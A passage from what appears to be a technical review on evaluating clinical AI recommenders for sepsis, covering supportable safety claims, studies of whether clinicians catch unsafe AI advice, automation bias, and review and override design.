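In reply, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) prove in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that preferences about harm can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including consistent ranking, if the decision-maker ranks complete situations: the treatment given, its outcome, and what would have happened under the alternatives. They argue that the cycle appears because Sawant and Stensrud compare the treatments two at a time and look only at the outcomes that occur.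 Ranking all three together removes the cycle. However, the choice between two drugs can then depend on whether a third is available, so a hospital that added a new drug to its list might have to reverse its preference between two old ones.

Gelman and Mikhaeil object to the rule with the example of a person who must choose between a one-in-six and a one-in-seven chance of being shot. If a death caused by choosing the safer gun counts twice as much as a life saved by it, and the two guns' outcomes are independent, the rule selects the more dangerous gun. Koch and colleagues reply that the same weights could be sensible for a judge deciding whether to impose bail, because the state has special reason to avoid causing harm. That is fair, but a patient who only wants to survive is in the same position as the person choosing between the guns.

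The reply shows that caring about individual harm is coherent, but it doesn't make that harm measurable. With two treatments, two outcomes and equal weight on help and harm, the dispute doesn't affect which treatment to choose, because the share of patients helped minus the share harmed is just the difference in survival. It does matter if a doctor counts a death caused by treatment as twice as bad as a death the treatment failed to prevent. In the trial where the new treatment raised survival from 70% to 75%, that doctor should use it only if it harms fewer than 5% of patients, and the trial's results are consistent with any share up to 25%.

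Koch and colleagues show that data can settle the average value of a treatment, whatever the patients are like, only if that value is a sum of separate terms, each depending on the outcome under one treatment. With two treatments, any rule based on such a value makes the same recommendations as some ordinary rule that ignores the outcomes that didn't happen. With three or more, the recommendations from the two kinds of rule can differ.

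The average difference measured in a randomised trial is the better main figure to promise clinicians, since it is the quantity a trial can establish. The range for the harm rate should appear beside it, because a clinician who hears only "five more survivors per hundred" may assume that nobody was worse off.

### What a developer can say

A developer might make the statements below about a sepsis recommender. Each supportable statement applies to a fixed version of the software, used on patients like those in the test.

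| Statement | Supportable? | Evidence needed, or what is wrong | Wording to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fewer than 1% of patients will receive advice that breaks our dosing rules." | Yes | No breaches at any step in about 300 new, independent patients | Add the rules, the hospitals, the number of patients and "with 95% confidence" |
| "The advice is 99% safe." | No | Obeying written rules doesn't show that patients avoid harm | "In 300 patients, no advice broke the four rules listed here." |
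| "Under 0.1% of recommendations are unsafe", from 4,200 recommendations to 300 patients | No | Failures in the same patient are related | "Probably fewer than 1% of patients will receive any unsafe advice." |
| "It rarely leaves very low blood pressure untreated." | Only with a targeted test | About 300 patients who had very low blood pressure, for a limit of 1% | "We tested 300 such patients and found no failures", or the actual figures |
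| "Our 90% intervals contain the outcome nine times in ten." | Yes, on average | Calibration on similar patients, for the outcome of the recommended treatment | Add "across all patients; coverage was lower in these groups", with figures |
| "There is a 90% chance that this patient's outcome is in the interval." | No | The guarantee is an average over patients | "Intervals made this way are right for about 90% of patients like those we tested." |
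| "The intervals will be just as reliable at your hospital." | No, until someone checks | Coverage on local patients with known outcomes | "We checked 100 of your patients, and the intervals were right for 91." |
| "More patients survive with the advice." | Yes, after a randomised trial | A difference in survival, with its confidence interval | "Survival was 75% with the advice and 70% without." For past records alone: "Records suggest a benefit that no trial has confirmed." |
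| "The advice harms fewer than 1% of patients." | Rarely | A trial gives only a range, which is narrow when bad outcomes are rare | "On average more patients survived. Between 0% and 25% may have done worse than they would have without the advice." |
| "We limit harm to 2.5% of patients." | Yes, for a good-or-bad outcome | Conformal policy learning on data from a randomised trial | Add "of all patients, treated or not", how many go untreated, and the effect on average survival |

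## Whether clinicians catch unsafe recommendations

Clinicians can use a stated error limit to judge how much unsafe advice to expect, and the hospital then relies on them to stop it. Researchers have tested whether clinicians do so by showing them good and bad advice and recording their decisions, with conflicting results. In a sepsis simulation, intensive-care physicians stopped about five in six dangerous doses. In a mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated four in five images correctly when given good suggestions, but only one in five when given bad ones.

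### Measuring well-placed trust

Clinicians trust a recommender appropriately if they stop its unsafe recommendations and let the safe ones through. The catch rate, c, is the share of unsafe recommendations they stop, and the false rejection rate, r, is the share of safe recommendations they stop. Both rates are needed, because a clinician who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100% but also a false rejection rate of 100%. The gap between c and r measures how well a clinician can tell safe recommendations from unsafe ones. A clinician who decided by coin toss would stop about half of each, leaving a gap near zero.

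The overall acceptance rate is much easier to collect, since nobody has to judge which advice was safe. It equals

(1 − u)(1 − r) + u(1 − c)

where u is the share of advice that is unsafe. If u is 2%, the difference between catching every unsafe recommendation and catching none changes the acceptance rate by only two percentage points. A small difference in how clinicians treat safe advice would hide that completely. Each clinician below receives 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them unsafe, and accepts 950.

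| Clinician | Unsafe advice stopped | Safe advice stopped | Acceptance rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each dose against the patient | 18 of 20 | 32 of 980 | 95% | 90% |
| Rejects one recommendation in 20 at random | 1 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 95% | 5% |
| Rejects only unfamiliar doses, when the unsafe ones look familiar | 0 of 20 | 50 of 980 | 95% | 0% |

Acceptance rates also include clinicians who would have chosen the recommended treatment anyway. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), intensive-care clinicians chose the recommended sepsis treatment about 42% of the time when they saw the recommendation and 33% of the time when they didn't.

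To separate influence from coincidence, researchers can record a clinician's decision before and after the advice appears and calculate

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

A doctor who plans a vasopressor dose of 0.10, sees advice of 0.50 and settles on 0.20 has moved a quarter of the way toward the advice. That fraction measures how much the advice influenced the doctor, but not whether the change was good. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that evaluations based on trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to show when the software is useful to clinicians and when it isn't.

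### The Imperial College simulation

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, directly measured how often physicians catch unsafe recommendations. They put 38 intensive-care physicians, one at a time, in a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. The physician then saw a recommendation on a screen and prescribed again. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out, so a physician could disagree with a dose without calling it dangerous.

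The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Each physician received six, for 228 trials in all. Four of the six were safe, and two involved extreme over- or underdosing. For example, one unsafe recommendation was to raise the vasopressor dose dramatically in a patient with infected, leaky heart valves and already high blood pressure.

| | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
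|---|---|---|
| Physician stopped it | 83% (95% interval 75 to 91) | 29% (21 to 37) |
| Physician stopped it or wanted a second opinion | 92% | Not reported |
| Physician wanted a second opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |

According to the paper's abstract, 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this figure includes physicians who only asked for a second opinion. In round numbers, physicians stopped 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, asked for help without stopping 7, and did neither for 6. Festor and colleagues assume that a senior doctor would most likely have rejected those 7, which is plausible for such extreme doses, but no senior doctor took part. The researchers also asked physicians whether they wanted support for their own prescription, and wanting support isn't the same as doubting the advice.

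Junior physicians, who had less than five years' experience in intensive care, stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and seniors stopped 83%, a difference that could easily be chance. Juniors also asked for a second opinion far more often (70% against 28%). If those requests count as catches, juniors caught 94% and seniors 91%. The percentages imply that juniors failed to stop about 7 of their 34 unsafe recommendations and asked for help with about 5 of those 7, as expected if they generally asked 70% of the time. This habit protects patients only if a senior doctor is free to respond that often.

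The false rejection rate of 29% is high, probably because doctors disagree so much about how to treat sepsis. The physicians' first prescriptions varied widely even though they had identical information, so a dose that most experts consider safe could look wrong to a particular doctor. If physicians kept these rates on a ward where 2% of recommendations were unsafe, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would reject about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones. About one rejection in 18 would stop an unsafe recommendation. Rejecting a safe dose does no harm if the doctor's own dose is equally good, but then the tool isn't helping either. Doctors who overrode harmless advice that often would probably stop using the tool or stop checking it.

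In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, had stopped the recommendation but then agreed to let it through. The other 36 didn't change their minds. Two people are too few for a reliable rate, but the result shows that a colleague can persuade a physician to accept an unsafe recommendation they had already stopped. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the tool's benefits, limitations and legal position might have prevented this.

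A catch rate based on the stop question misses one kind of error, because a physician can stop unsafe advice and still move their own prescription towards it. Vasopressor prescriptions shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The influence score didn't differ significantly between the two, but the unsafe doses were further from the physicians' initial doses, so the same proportional shift meant a larger change in dose. The physicians who shifted most tended to be those who wanted a second opinion.

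Several features of the simulation probably raised the catch rate. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could overstate how often doctors stop bad advice. The physicians were under no time pressure, and they knew that the tool had done well on past records but had not been tested prospectively. They chose their own dose before seeing the advice, and the researchers asked them directly whether they would stop the recommended dose. A third of the advice was unsafe, far more than any hospital would tolerate. The participants were volunteers recruited mainly through one London hospital group, and 21% had some experience of AI research. Using a mannequin may have lowered the catch rate, because it gives a doctor less information than a real patient does. On balance, 83% is better read as an optimistic figure for single, glaring errors than as an estimate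 for a ward.

### Where the physicians looked

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used these data to study how physicians recognised unsafe advice. They counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one place. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, and almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself.

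The same screen showed four explanations for each recommendation:

- how much better the model rated its choice than the alternatives
- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five patient features that contributed most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the model

Physicians paid no clearly greater attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe (a mean of 94 fixations against 75), although explanations are supposed to help them reject bad advice by exposing its faulty reasoning. They also did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

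Most likely they didn't need to, because they had just examined the patient and settled on a dose, so an extreme number looked wrong immediately. This is reassuring about extreme doses but not about subtle errors, which clinicians would have to go back to the patient's data to spot.

The study is weaker evidence about explanations in general. Nineteen physicians were too few to detect a modest difference in attention. The explanations were also identical in the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so studying them closely would not have helped a physician tell the two apart. The data do undermine the use of questionnaires to evaluate explanations. Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

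Other self-reports are no more reliable. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes 185 medical students who diagnosed cases before and after using AI. The 65 whose accuracy improved and the 26 whose accuracy fell both rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their answers, but not whether it had improved them.

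### Experiments in which clinicians followed bad advice

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested a treatment decision in which errors were harder to see. In 2019 they asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. Each clinician saw 5 cases without advice and 12 with simulated advice, a third of which was wrong. Five experts in psychiatric drugs had graded 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a poor one (0).

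| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without advice | 0.357 |
| Clinicians with right advice | 0.384 |
| Clinicians with wrong advice | 0.299 |
| Clinicians with wrong advice and a list of the patient features behind it | 0.262 |
| The simulated software alone | 0.667 |

Wrong advice significantly lowered the clinicians' scores, but right advice did not significantly raise them. Across all cases with advice, clinicians scored 0.356, almost the same as without it. They did not use most of the right advice, and they followed some of the wrong advice. Their confidence hardly changed, so they were unaware that they had chosen worse.

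The wrong recommendations were ordinary antidepressants that didn't suit the patient. In one case, the software put venlafaxine first for someone with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Such an error is much easier to miss than a massive overdose. However, Jacobs and colleagues recruited through social media, and participants reviewing 17 online cases for a $20 gift card may take less care than they would with patients.

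*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) used mistakes that a real model had made, which makes its experiment more informative about ordinary errors. The researchers gave 259 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The software's advice was diagnostic, rating the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but the researchers scored the clinicians' treatment choices among antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

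On the conditions where the model was wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without its predictions and 50% of the time with them. With the predictions, they gave treatment 55% of the time when the patient didn't need it, up from 40%, and failed to give it 41% of the time when the patient did, up from 31%. Hiding the wrong predictions only partly reversed the decline. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness may have contributed slightly to the decline.

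Some of the largest effects come from studies of diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases.

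Physicians given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose suggestions included planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the planted errors didn't lower scores in the other three cases, they lowered scores in the affected cases by about 28 points. Physicians could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed suggestions were worse than none.

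In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
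|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong. The design doesn't establish how many they would have got wrong without a suggestion.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower figure. Pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these and overturned a correct judgement in 38. The paper divides 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, where this error was impossible. Experts must therefore have followed more than 7% of the wrong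 advice, possibly much more.

Explanations did not protect clinicians in these experiments. In the antidepressant study, clinicians did significantly worse with wrong advice than with no advice only when the advice came with a list of patient features, although the differences between types of explanation could be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier randomised study by Jabbour's group in which systematically biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. Clinicians may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality without checking the reasons it gives.

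### Advice taken in part, and good advice left unused

The think-aloud study by Sivaraman and colleagues shows that treatment decisions poorly fit the assumption in most of these experiments that a clinician either follows or rejects advice. They rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records from the same Boston hospital and gave its recommendations to 24 intensive-care clinicians. Each clinician talked through four cases, the first without advice and the other three with it, and decided whether to raise, lower or maintain fluids and vasopressors. The researchers chose moments when the model disagreed with what doctors most often did.

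| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 7 | Kept to their own assessment in all 21 decisions |
| Negotiated | 12 | Took parts of it and rejected or postponed others; 18 of 36 decisions were their own entirely |
| Considered | 3 | Followed it completely in 3 of 9 decisions and not at all in the other 6 |
| Relied | 2 | Accepted at least some part of it every time |

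Half the clinicians negotiated with the recommendations. One didn't object to a small dose of vasopressor but would have given fluids first and added the drug a couple of hours later if the patient hadn't responded. That may well be good medicine, but the AI Clinician's estimated value on past records doesn't cover it, because the estimate assumes that doctors give both recommended doses at every step.

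The advice also seemed to lead some clinicians to treatments that neither the AI nor most unaided senior physicians had chosen. Without the advice, 63% of decisions matched the senior physicians' majority choice, compared with 50% with it. Of the 36 assisted decisions that differed from the majority choice, only 6 fully matched the AI's recommendation. These differences were not statistically significant, and there were only four patients. Still, a hospital that tested the software and its doctors separately would not observe these treatments.

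Clinicians often had good reasons to resist. Eleven said they would first gather more information at the bedside, for instance by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether fluid would help. Such checks could expose faults caused by missing data. Other reasons had less to do with safety. The model's dose bands included 75 mL of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eight expected the software to repeat the treatment guidelines and distrusted it when it didn't.

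The benefit of a recommender meant to improve on current practice comes from the cases where it departs from what doctors would do, but doctors also recognise dangerous doses by how unexpected they are. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". Clinicians who reject every recommendation that looks strange will catch many errors but lose most of that benefit.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic scores, even though the model alone scored higher. One proposed explanation was that physicians lacked skill in prompting it.

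Everett, Bunning and colleagues later reused the same cases in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with the clinician's. This time the 70 clinicians improved, from 75% with conventional resources to between 82% and 85%. So physicians in the earlier trial probably rejected some of the good advice because of how they and the software worked together, rather than because of settled distrust.

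There is less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot assisted consultations. Physicians' notes, including their treatment plans, were nearly impossible to tell apart with and without its help. The paper presents this as evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's output. But the notes would look equally similar if physicians had ignored useful suggestions, or if the chatbot mostly suggested what they already planned to do.

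### What could reconcile the results

| Task | Bad advice | Own answer first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis doses (treatment) | Extreme doses | Yes | Physicians stopped 83% |
| Antidepressants (treatment) | Plausible but poor choice of drug | No | Average score fell from 0.357 to 0.299 |
| Respiratory failure (treatment) | A real model's mistakes | No | Correct treatment fell from 62% to 50% |
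| Written cases (diagnosis) | Planted errors in half the cases | Not required | Score 14 points lower than with error-free advice |
| Mammograms (diagnosis) | Wrong category for 12 of 40 images | No | 20% to 46% correct when the advice was wrong |
| Tumour-cell share (diagnosis) | Estimate on the wrong side of a threshold | Yes | 38 correct judgements overturned in 560 assessments |

The studies measure different things, so they can't be ranked by catch rate, but their differences suggest when clinicians are likely to catch errors.

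Whether clinicians catch an unsafe recommendation probably depends most on how obvious the error is. An extreme vasopressor dose conflicts with a number on the monitor, while a poor antidepressant choice or a subtly wrong mammogram rating takes work to check. Treatment advice is often very hard to verify, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more as advice becomes harder to verify.

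For this reason, doctors would find it difficult to catch some of the hazards already identified for sepsis. One is a sudden swing in vasopressor dose, which the simulation couldn't test because doctors made only one decision per patient. Another is advice to leave very low blood pressure untreated. Doctors often make that choice themselves, and a doctor who would have done so has no reason to object.

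The physicians in the simulation had written down a dose before seeing the advice, so they could compare the two. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics of its own research, reports that clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement.

But deference helps when the advice is good. Everett and colleagues randomised clinicians to see the AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial doesn't measure how often clinicians catch unsafe advice, because nobody had planted errors in it. Among clinicians who answered first, however, scores on these decisions fell in 8% of cases after they consulted the AI.

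Having clinicians commit to an answer first also made the model more likely to repeat their diagnoses, a side effect that seems specific to language models. The model's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it received the clinician's answer along with the case, compared with 3% when it produced its list first. A model that has seen the clinician's answer is therefore less likely to expose a mistake in it.

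None of the treatment experiments reproduced the workload of a busy ward. In the pathology study, automation bias occurred at a rate of about 7% with or without time pressure, but time pressure appeared to make the resulting errors larger. These results may not carry over to sepsis, where a doctor under pressure may skip the examination that makes an extreme dose look wrong.

Clinicians with more training usually lose less accuracy when given bad advice, but they still lose some. In the respiratory-failure study, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among doctors. It fell by 9 points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before and by 12 among those who hadn't, but the study was too small to test either difference.

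Familiarity with AI is a less reliable guide to whether clinicians will catch unsafe recommendations. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, while those who called themselves extremely familiar with it did so 5% of the time. But the more familiar clinicians chose worse drugs on average and were more confident. They seem to have rejected good and bad advice alike, even though two-thirds of it was right.

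**Prior warnings.** The simulation's physicians knew that the tool lacked prospective testing, whereas the mammography readers first saw ten correct suggestions in a row. This difference could easily have affected the results, but none of these experiments varied the warning by itself. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of instruction and still did worse with flawed suggestions, so a general warning that AI makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough. Hospital use will also come to resemble the mammography experiment, because a recommender that is right 98% of the time usually gives clinicians a long run of good advice before the first bad recommendation.

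### Estimating the catch rate for a particular recommender

A developer can't use the simulation's 83% catch rate in a safety case for a different tool, because the rate depends on which errors the tool makes. Suppose a recommender makes 20 unsafe recommendations in 1,000, of which 5 are extreme and 15 are subtle. If clinicians stop 83% of the extreme ones and 40% of the subtle ones, their overall catch rate is about 51%.

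A test of whether clinicians catch unsafe recommendations should use errors that the recommender actually made on past records, in roughly the same proportions, with enough examples of each serious hazard to report results for each one separately. If real errors are too rare, experts can write more, but these should include doses that would be reasonable for someone else and are wrong for the patient in the case. Most of the advice in the test should be safe, and clinicians should see it at the same point in their work as they will on the ward.

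The sample-size calculation is the same as for the rate of unsafe recommendations. To claim a catch rate above 90% with 95% confidence, a developer needs 29 independent trials with no misses, 46 with one miss or 76 with three. The Imperial College physicians missed 13 of 76, which supports a claim of above 74% for extreme doses under the study's conditions. The true limit is probably somewhat lower, because each physician contributed two trials.

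## Designing review and override

A hospital can estimate how many unsafe doses will reach patients by combining the recommender's error rate with the share of errors that clinicians miss:

residual risk = h × u × (1 − c)

Here h is the share of decisions at which the patient is in a hazardous condition, u is the share of those decisions for which the model's recommendation is unsafe, and c is the catch rate. In Festor and colleagues' hazard analysis of the AI Clinician, h was about 16% and u about 12% for the retrained model, or about 19 unsafe recommendations per 1,000 decisions. Physicians in the Imperial College simulation stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations, so about 3 of the 19 would reach patients at that rate. If every request for a second opinion also ended in a rejection, the catch rate would be 92%, and about 1.5 would reach patients.

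These rates are per decision. With about 14 recommendations per stay, an error rate of 3 per 1,000 decisions would expose roughly 4% of patients to at least one unsafe dose if errors fell at random.

The physicians also stopped 29% of safe advice. At that rate they would reject about 300 of the 1,000 recommendations, and only about one rejection in 19 would be of unsafe advice. False rejections carry a risk because the doctor then has to choose a dose. By the same four rules, 2.2% of clinicians' decisions were unsafe. If that rate held for all 300 rejected recommendations, six or seven of the replacement doses would be unsafe, twice the number of unsafe recommendations the physicians failed to stop. The total, about 10 unsafe doses per 1,000 decisions, would still be less than half the 22 expected from clinicians alone, but only if doctors and software tend to make unsafe choices for different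 patients.

### Shared errors and fading attention

Clinicians and recommenders often go wrong on the same cases. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured this for diagnosis. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but showed its suggestions in about half. When the AI's favoured diagnosis was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 39% of the time if not. The difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95% interval 0.89 to 5.19).

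Much of the agreement with wrong advice did not come from deference. The assistant received only the information the doctor asked for, so both could be wrong if the doctor forgot a question. The researchers chose difficult cases, which probably raised the rate of shared errors, but those are also the cases where a hospital most needs the doctor's and the assistant's judgments to be independent.

Clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated in 54% of the sepsis cases where it occurred. If these clinicians never object when the software makes the same choice, and the other 46% object at the simulation's rate of 83%, clinicians would catch this hazard 38% of the time (0.46 × 0.83).

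Clinicians also become less watchful when errors are rare, which visual search researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* gives the example of mammography, where only 3 to 5 screens in 1,000 show a cancer and this rarity makes readers more likely to miss one.

Some of this is rational. If missing an unsafe dose is ten times as bad as rejecting a safe one, a doctor should reject advice once the odds that it is unsafe exceed 1 to 10. In the simulation, a third of the advice was unsafe, so the odds started at 1 to 2 and a doctor needed some reassurance before accepting it. On a ward with 19 unsafe recommendations per 1,000, the odds start at about 1 to 51, and something about the dose has to raise them fivefold to justify rejection. A doctor on the ward would therefore need about 25 times as much evidence to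 reject advice as one in the simulation.

According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people rely on automation more as it becomes more reliable, though by less than the improvement warrants. A better model may therefore get less scrutiny. If developers halved the AI Clinician's rate of unsafe doses, and clinicians caught only 66% of them instead of 83% as a result, just as many unsafe doses would reach patients as before.

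Seeing the software fail restores attention, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents on non-medical tasks, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, but clinicians on a ward would typically see about 50 acceptable recommendations between unsafe ones, so their renewed attention could fade before the next unsafe one.

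As a partial remedy, airport security inserts fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners inspect. A hospital could plant unsafe recommendations in the same way, provided the software intercepts any that a doctor accepts. This would also measure how often doctors catch unsafe recommendations under real working conditions.

The calculation can allow for all this by splitting the errors into types:

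residual risk = h × u × Σ fᵢ(1 − cᵢ)

where fᵢ is the share of unsafe recommendations of type i and cᵢ is the catch rate for that type. With the same 19 unsafe recommendations, the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Overall catch rate | Unsafe doses reaching patients, per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All errors are as obvious as in the simulation | 83% | 3.3 |
| The same, and every second opinion leads to a rejection | 92% | 1.5 |
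| Half the errors are untreated low blood pressure, caught 38% of the time | 61% | 7.6 |
| A quarter are obvious (83% caught) and the rest subtle (40% caught) | 51% | 9.5 |
| The same, with inattention halving both catch rates | 25% | 14 |

The 40% is a guess, although inexperienced radiologists did worse than that when given wrong suggestions. Failures to treat may be especially easy to miss. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that omissions can be harder to spot than wrong statements because the reader has to notice that something is missing. A subtle error probably does less harm than a massive overdose, so 14 subtle errors aren't four times as bad as 3 glaring ones. But anyone who relies on the first row in a safety case should have to show that the recommender's real errors are obvious.

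### Asking for the clinician's plan first

Asking doctors for a dose before they see the advice, as the simulation did, is probably the cheapest protection against automation bias.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice can also make doctors resist good advice. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were right. Answering first also takes time. In the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered first spent an average of 688 seconds on a case, against 631 for those who saw the AI's analysis first. The difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions.

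A clinician's plan can also bias a language model's advice. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models in 21 configurations. Some prompts included the reasoning of a fictional clinician who had missed the diagnosis and proposed harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that expert raters considered potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11%. Newer models may do better, but when a model repeats a doctor's dangerous proposal as a second opinion, the doctor will be more confident in it.

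Telling the model to think independently did not prevent this in either study. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs reduced the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%, averaged across models. A simpler fix is to generate the advice before the model receives the clinician's plan, while still recording that plan. The AI Clinician doesn't have this problem, because the doctor's intended dose is not one of its inputs.

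### Ranges instead of single doses

Showing a range of doses seems more honest than showing one, because several are often about equally good. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) built such a display in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*. They trained on repeated resamples of 21,189 intensive-care stays to get a confidence range for the value of each of 30 dose combinations. The display marks a dose red if its value is clearly below that of the best dose, and green if it isn't. Blue marks doses that never appear in the data for similar patients, to show the doctor that the software has no basis for rating them.

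The red area covers 69.9% of the decisions doctors made. It is more likely that the green ranges are too narrow than that doctors choose badly most of the time, because the confidence ranges account for chance variation between samples but not for confounding. A ward that raised a warning for every red dose would therefore warn doctors about most of their dosing decisions.

A menu of options can also work less well than a single recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues randomised 228 critical-care physicians to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. The cases were complex, and the model often did badly on them.

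| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format differed significantly from having no advice, but showing a single recommendation did significantly better than showing options to avoid. When the single recommendation was poor, physicians tended to move to a neighbouring treatment, for example by keeping the suggested fluids and changing the vasopressor. These treatments were far more often optimal than choices further away. Physicians who saw several options were more likely to choose one of them, whether the options were good or bad, and some complained of conflicting recommendations. The researchers suggest that a simple recommendation left physicians more attention for the patient.

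A recommender could also suggest a target instead of a fixed dose. Intensive-care doctors usually set a target blood pressure and let the bedside nurse adjust the dose to reach it, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge in their account of the simulation. Suggesting a target and a maximum dose would fit this practice better than fixing a dose for four hours. But it would be a different policy, so estimates of how well the fixed doses work wouldn't apply to it.

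### Withholding advice when the model is unsure

Software can also decline to give advice. Engineers call this selective prediction, and the idea goes back to Chow's analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejected cases, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*. The model gives each case x an uncertainty score s(x), and the software answers only if

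s(x) ≤ τ

where τ is a threshold the developer chooses. For a model that outputs probabilities, a common score is the entropy, −Σ p log p. It is 0.69 when two diagnoses are equally likely and 0.20 when one has a probability of 95%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines the two quantities that the threshold trades against each other:

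coverage = P(s(x) ≤ τ)

selective risk = average loss among cases where s(x) ≤ τ

Coverage here means the share of cases the software answers, not the coverage of a conformal interval. Lowering τ reduces the number of answers and, if the uncertainty score is informative, also reduces the error rate among them.

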